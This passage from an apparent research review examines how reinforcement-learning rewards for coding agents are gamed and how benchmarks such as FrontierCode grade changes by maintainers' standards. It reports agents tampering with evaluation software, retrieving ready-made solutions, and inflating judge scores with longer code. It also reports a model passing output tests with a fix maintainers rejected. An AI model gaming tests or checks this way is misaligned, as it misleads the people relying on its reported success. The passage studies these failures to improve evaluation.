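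Shortcuts don't always come with a higher pass rate. In another analysis, 60.0% of all rollouts on the training tasks passed. The pass rate was 72.3% among the 4.3% of rollouts in which the agent retrieved a ready-made solution, but only 41.5% among those in which it tampered with the evaluation software. The Qwen team takes the lower pass rate as a sign that securing the environment had made tampering less rewarding. But agents may also tamper mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve, which would lower the pass rate even if tampering helped.

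#### Is every fixed reward bound to fail?

The paper studies four kinds of reward, and the researchers conclude more broadly that no fixed reward function stays effective as a model becomes more capable. If so, developers would have to keep updating their verifiers as the model improves.

| Task | Source of the reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Test suites and the monitor | Clean success of 60.5%, compared with 40.2% without the monitor |
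| Building web pages | A model that scores recordings of the page in use | A score on a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Everyday programming | Engineers' replies to a coding assistant | 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for plain imitation |
| Writing whole programs | An agent that inspects and tests the code | A benchmark score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for randomly chosen training data |

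The unmonitored run supports the claim in one case, since a fixed test suite stopped guiding the model towards honest solutions. But the main experiments never compare a fixed reward with an updated one. In the monitored run, the researchers regularly reviewed new rollouts and added the shortcuts they found to the monitor's list, though the original list might have worked just as well.

The web-page experiments suggest that better evidence can sometimes substitute for constantly updating the judge. When the judge was given only the code and screenshots, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. When the judge instead scored what happened as a program clicked through the page in a browser, test scores were higher and the code stayed about the same length, with no reported change to the judge during the run.

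In the same experiments, the researchers generated four pages for each request and fine-tuned the model on the ones the interactive judge chose. The model's result on the human evaluation rose by six points. However, this was a single round of fine-tuning, which gives a policy much less opportunity to exploit the judge's weaknesses than a long reinforcement-learning run.

For everyday programming, people supplied the training signal and mostly automatic benchmarks measured the result. Testing whether verified success tracks quality requires the reverse, with automatic verifiers supplying the training signal and people judging the work. The signal was also indirect, because it came from a language model that labelled the engineers' replies as approving, disapproving or neutral. Apart from the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral and only 3.5% were approving.

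Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A Sokoban puzzle is solved when every box is on a target, and a program can check that just as accurately when the player improves. The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, that no single procedure can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every possible program. But a developer only needs to check the programs an agent submits, and the theorem doesn't imply that this gets harder as the agent improves.

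In SpecBench, however, stronger models had smaller gaps under the same visible tests. Greater ability helps a model do the intended work as well as find shortcuts. A fixed reward seems to fail when a policy is trained for a long time against a check that covers only part of the task, and the policy can find what the check leaves out. To test how much updating the monitor contributes, researchers could train one policy with a frozen monitor and another with an updated one, then have people review samples from both.

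### Grading for mergeability

A benchmark can try to grade what maintainers care about, instead of correcting test results afterwards. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark they built this way for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. They worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote criteria for an acceptable change.

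Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would not merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other solution earns a weighted share of the points. Tests check the program's behaviour, and scripts check formatting and whether the change stays within the requested scope. The scope check could catch some of the unrequested changes that state checks miss. The agent's own tests must fail on the original faulty code, to show that they detect the problem. A language model judges matters such as readability.

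One task asks the agent to send every warning in a program through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output can't distinguish this from a proper solution. But if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, each multi-line warning will be split between two places. The maintainer classed this as a blocker.

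The maintainers wrote the criteria but don't review each submission, so the score only predicts what they would decide. To improve the criteria, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution and to write a valid solution that the criteria reject. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than on SWE-Bench Pro, based on their own analysis of agents' attempts. A blind review of graded solutions, like METR's, would be a stronger test.

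Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) sets a higher standard than version 1.1, with 43% more blockers and reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug that also exists in a parallel part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
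|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on the new version. These scores aren't merge rates, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. The share of solutions that clear every blocker is therefore at least as high as the score.

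### Long documents and research work

METR's maintainers judged code, and the Qwen team's human evaluation covered web pages. The evidence for long-document answers is less direct. LongRLVR's gains, for example, were on benchmarks with fixed answers, which don't show whether a reader could rely on the reasoning or citations. The human review by Meng and colleagues covered only outputs that the automatic check had rejected.

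In a counterpart to METR's study, experts would review the answers that a verifier accepts. They would need to read the full source documents, not only the cited pages, to catch omissions such as the missed amendment in the contract task.

The nearest evidence for research work comes from *We tried to automate Epoch*, in which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried models on the regular tasks of Epoch AI's staff, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available credit on average. This average may not show whether a piece of work is usable, because a project plan can meet most of the criteria and still contain a mistake that ruins it.

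In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard for an employee. A model can therefore score high on benchmarks and still produce research work that an employer wouldn't accept. Unlike METR, Hong didn't compare a verifier's verdict on each output with a person's, so the results can't show how often a reward based on citations or answer keys would accept a bad research report.

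### Can inflated scores still rank models?

Scores can be too high and still rank models correctly. METR warns against reading a pass rate as a real-world success rate, but not against using benchmarks to compare models. The formula for verified success implies that if two models have the same a and b, and J is positive, the one with the higher share of good outputs has the higher pass rate. If J is 0.75, a 10-point difference in the share of good outputs becomes a 7.5-point difference in verified success.

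The two versions of FrontierCode give some support to this defence. Of the 28 pairs among the eight models, 24 are in the same order on both versions, despite the stricter criteria and different tasks. The effect of training also carried over in one case. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), SWE-2 is Kimi K3 trained further with reinforcement learning. It scored 5.8 points more than Kimi K3 on version 1.1 and 6.2 points more on version 2.0, which came out after SWE-2. However, Cognition made both the model and the benchmarks, and the two versions share a grading method.

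Compared with models from other companies, however, SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Rankings are especially unreliable when most models score close to the maximum. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, six of the seven models that Cognition compared scored between 88% and 93%, and SWE-2 came first. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, it came fourth with 27.3%, compared with 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The two sets of tasks may require different skills, so both rankings could be right. Nearly every agent scored close to 100% on SpecBench's visible tests, so those scores couldn't be used to rank the agents.

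Even a judge that ranks models well may be a poor source of rewards. The Qwen team had two language models use detailed criteria to score web pages made by eight models for 671 tasks. The two judges' rankings of the models had correlations of 0.81 and 0.905 with the human ranking. But when comparing individual pages head-to-head, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, and the judge with the better overall ranking agreed less often. Ties may explain part of the disagreement.

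Averaging over hundreds of tasks cancels many of a judge's errors, so a small tendency to favour better pages is enough to rank models. GRPO compares a few rollouts on one task, so it can't average this way before it assigns an advantage. Many updates can average out random errors later, but not a judge's consistent preference for something other than quality.

The same problem appears when an evaluator selects training data. In the Qwen team's experiments with whole programs, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best of up to four programs 67.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the programs that Qwen 3.7 Plus rated at least 8 passed 59.5% of their tests on average, slightly less than the 61.1% for those that DeepSeek V4 Pro rated at least 8. A developer might reasonably use one evaluator to rank programs and another to select a clean training set.

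Whether an inflated reward still guides progress depends, as the ranking does, on whether the share of false positives stays about the same. In the MBPP experiment, that share hardly changed during training, and the inflated reward did no measurable harm. In the Qwen team's unmonitored run, the share of passes that relied on shortcuts grew, and ranking the two trained models by verified success put them in the wrong order.

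Verified success is therefore most trustworthy for comparing models that haven't trained against the verifier, and least trustworthy for comparing checkpoints from a run that trained against it. But developers need to compare those checkpoints to decide when to stop training and which one to keep.

Human reviewers can answer that question without judging every rollout. If they judged 100 randomly chosen passes at each of two stages, a fall from 76% good to 47.5% would exceed four standard errors. Detecting a fall from 76% to 70% at two standard errors would take about 440 passes per stage. The larger fall, which is the one that would ruin a training run, would take 200 reviews to find, fewer than METR's four maintainers completed.
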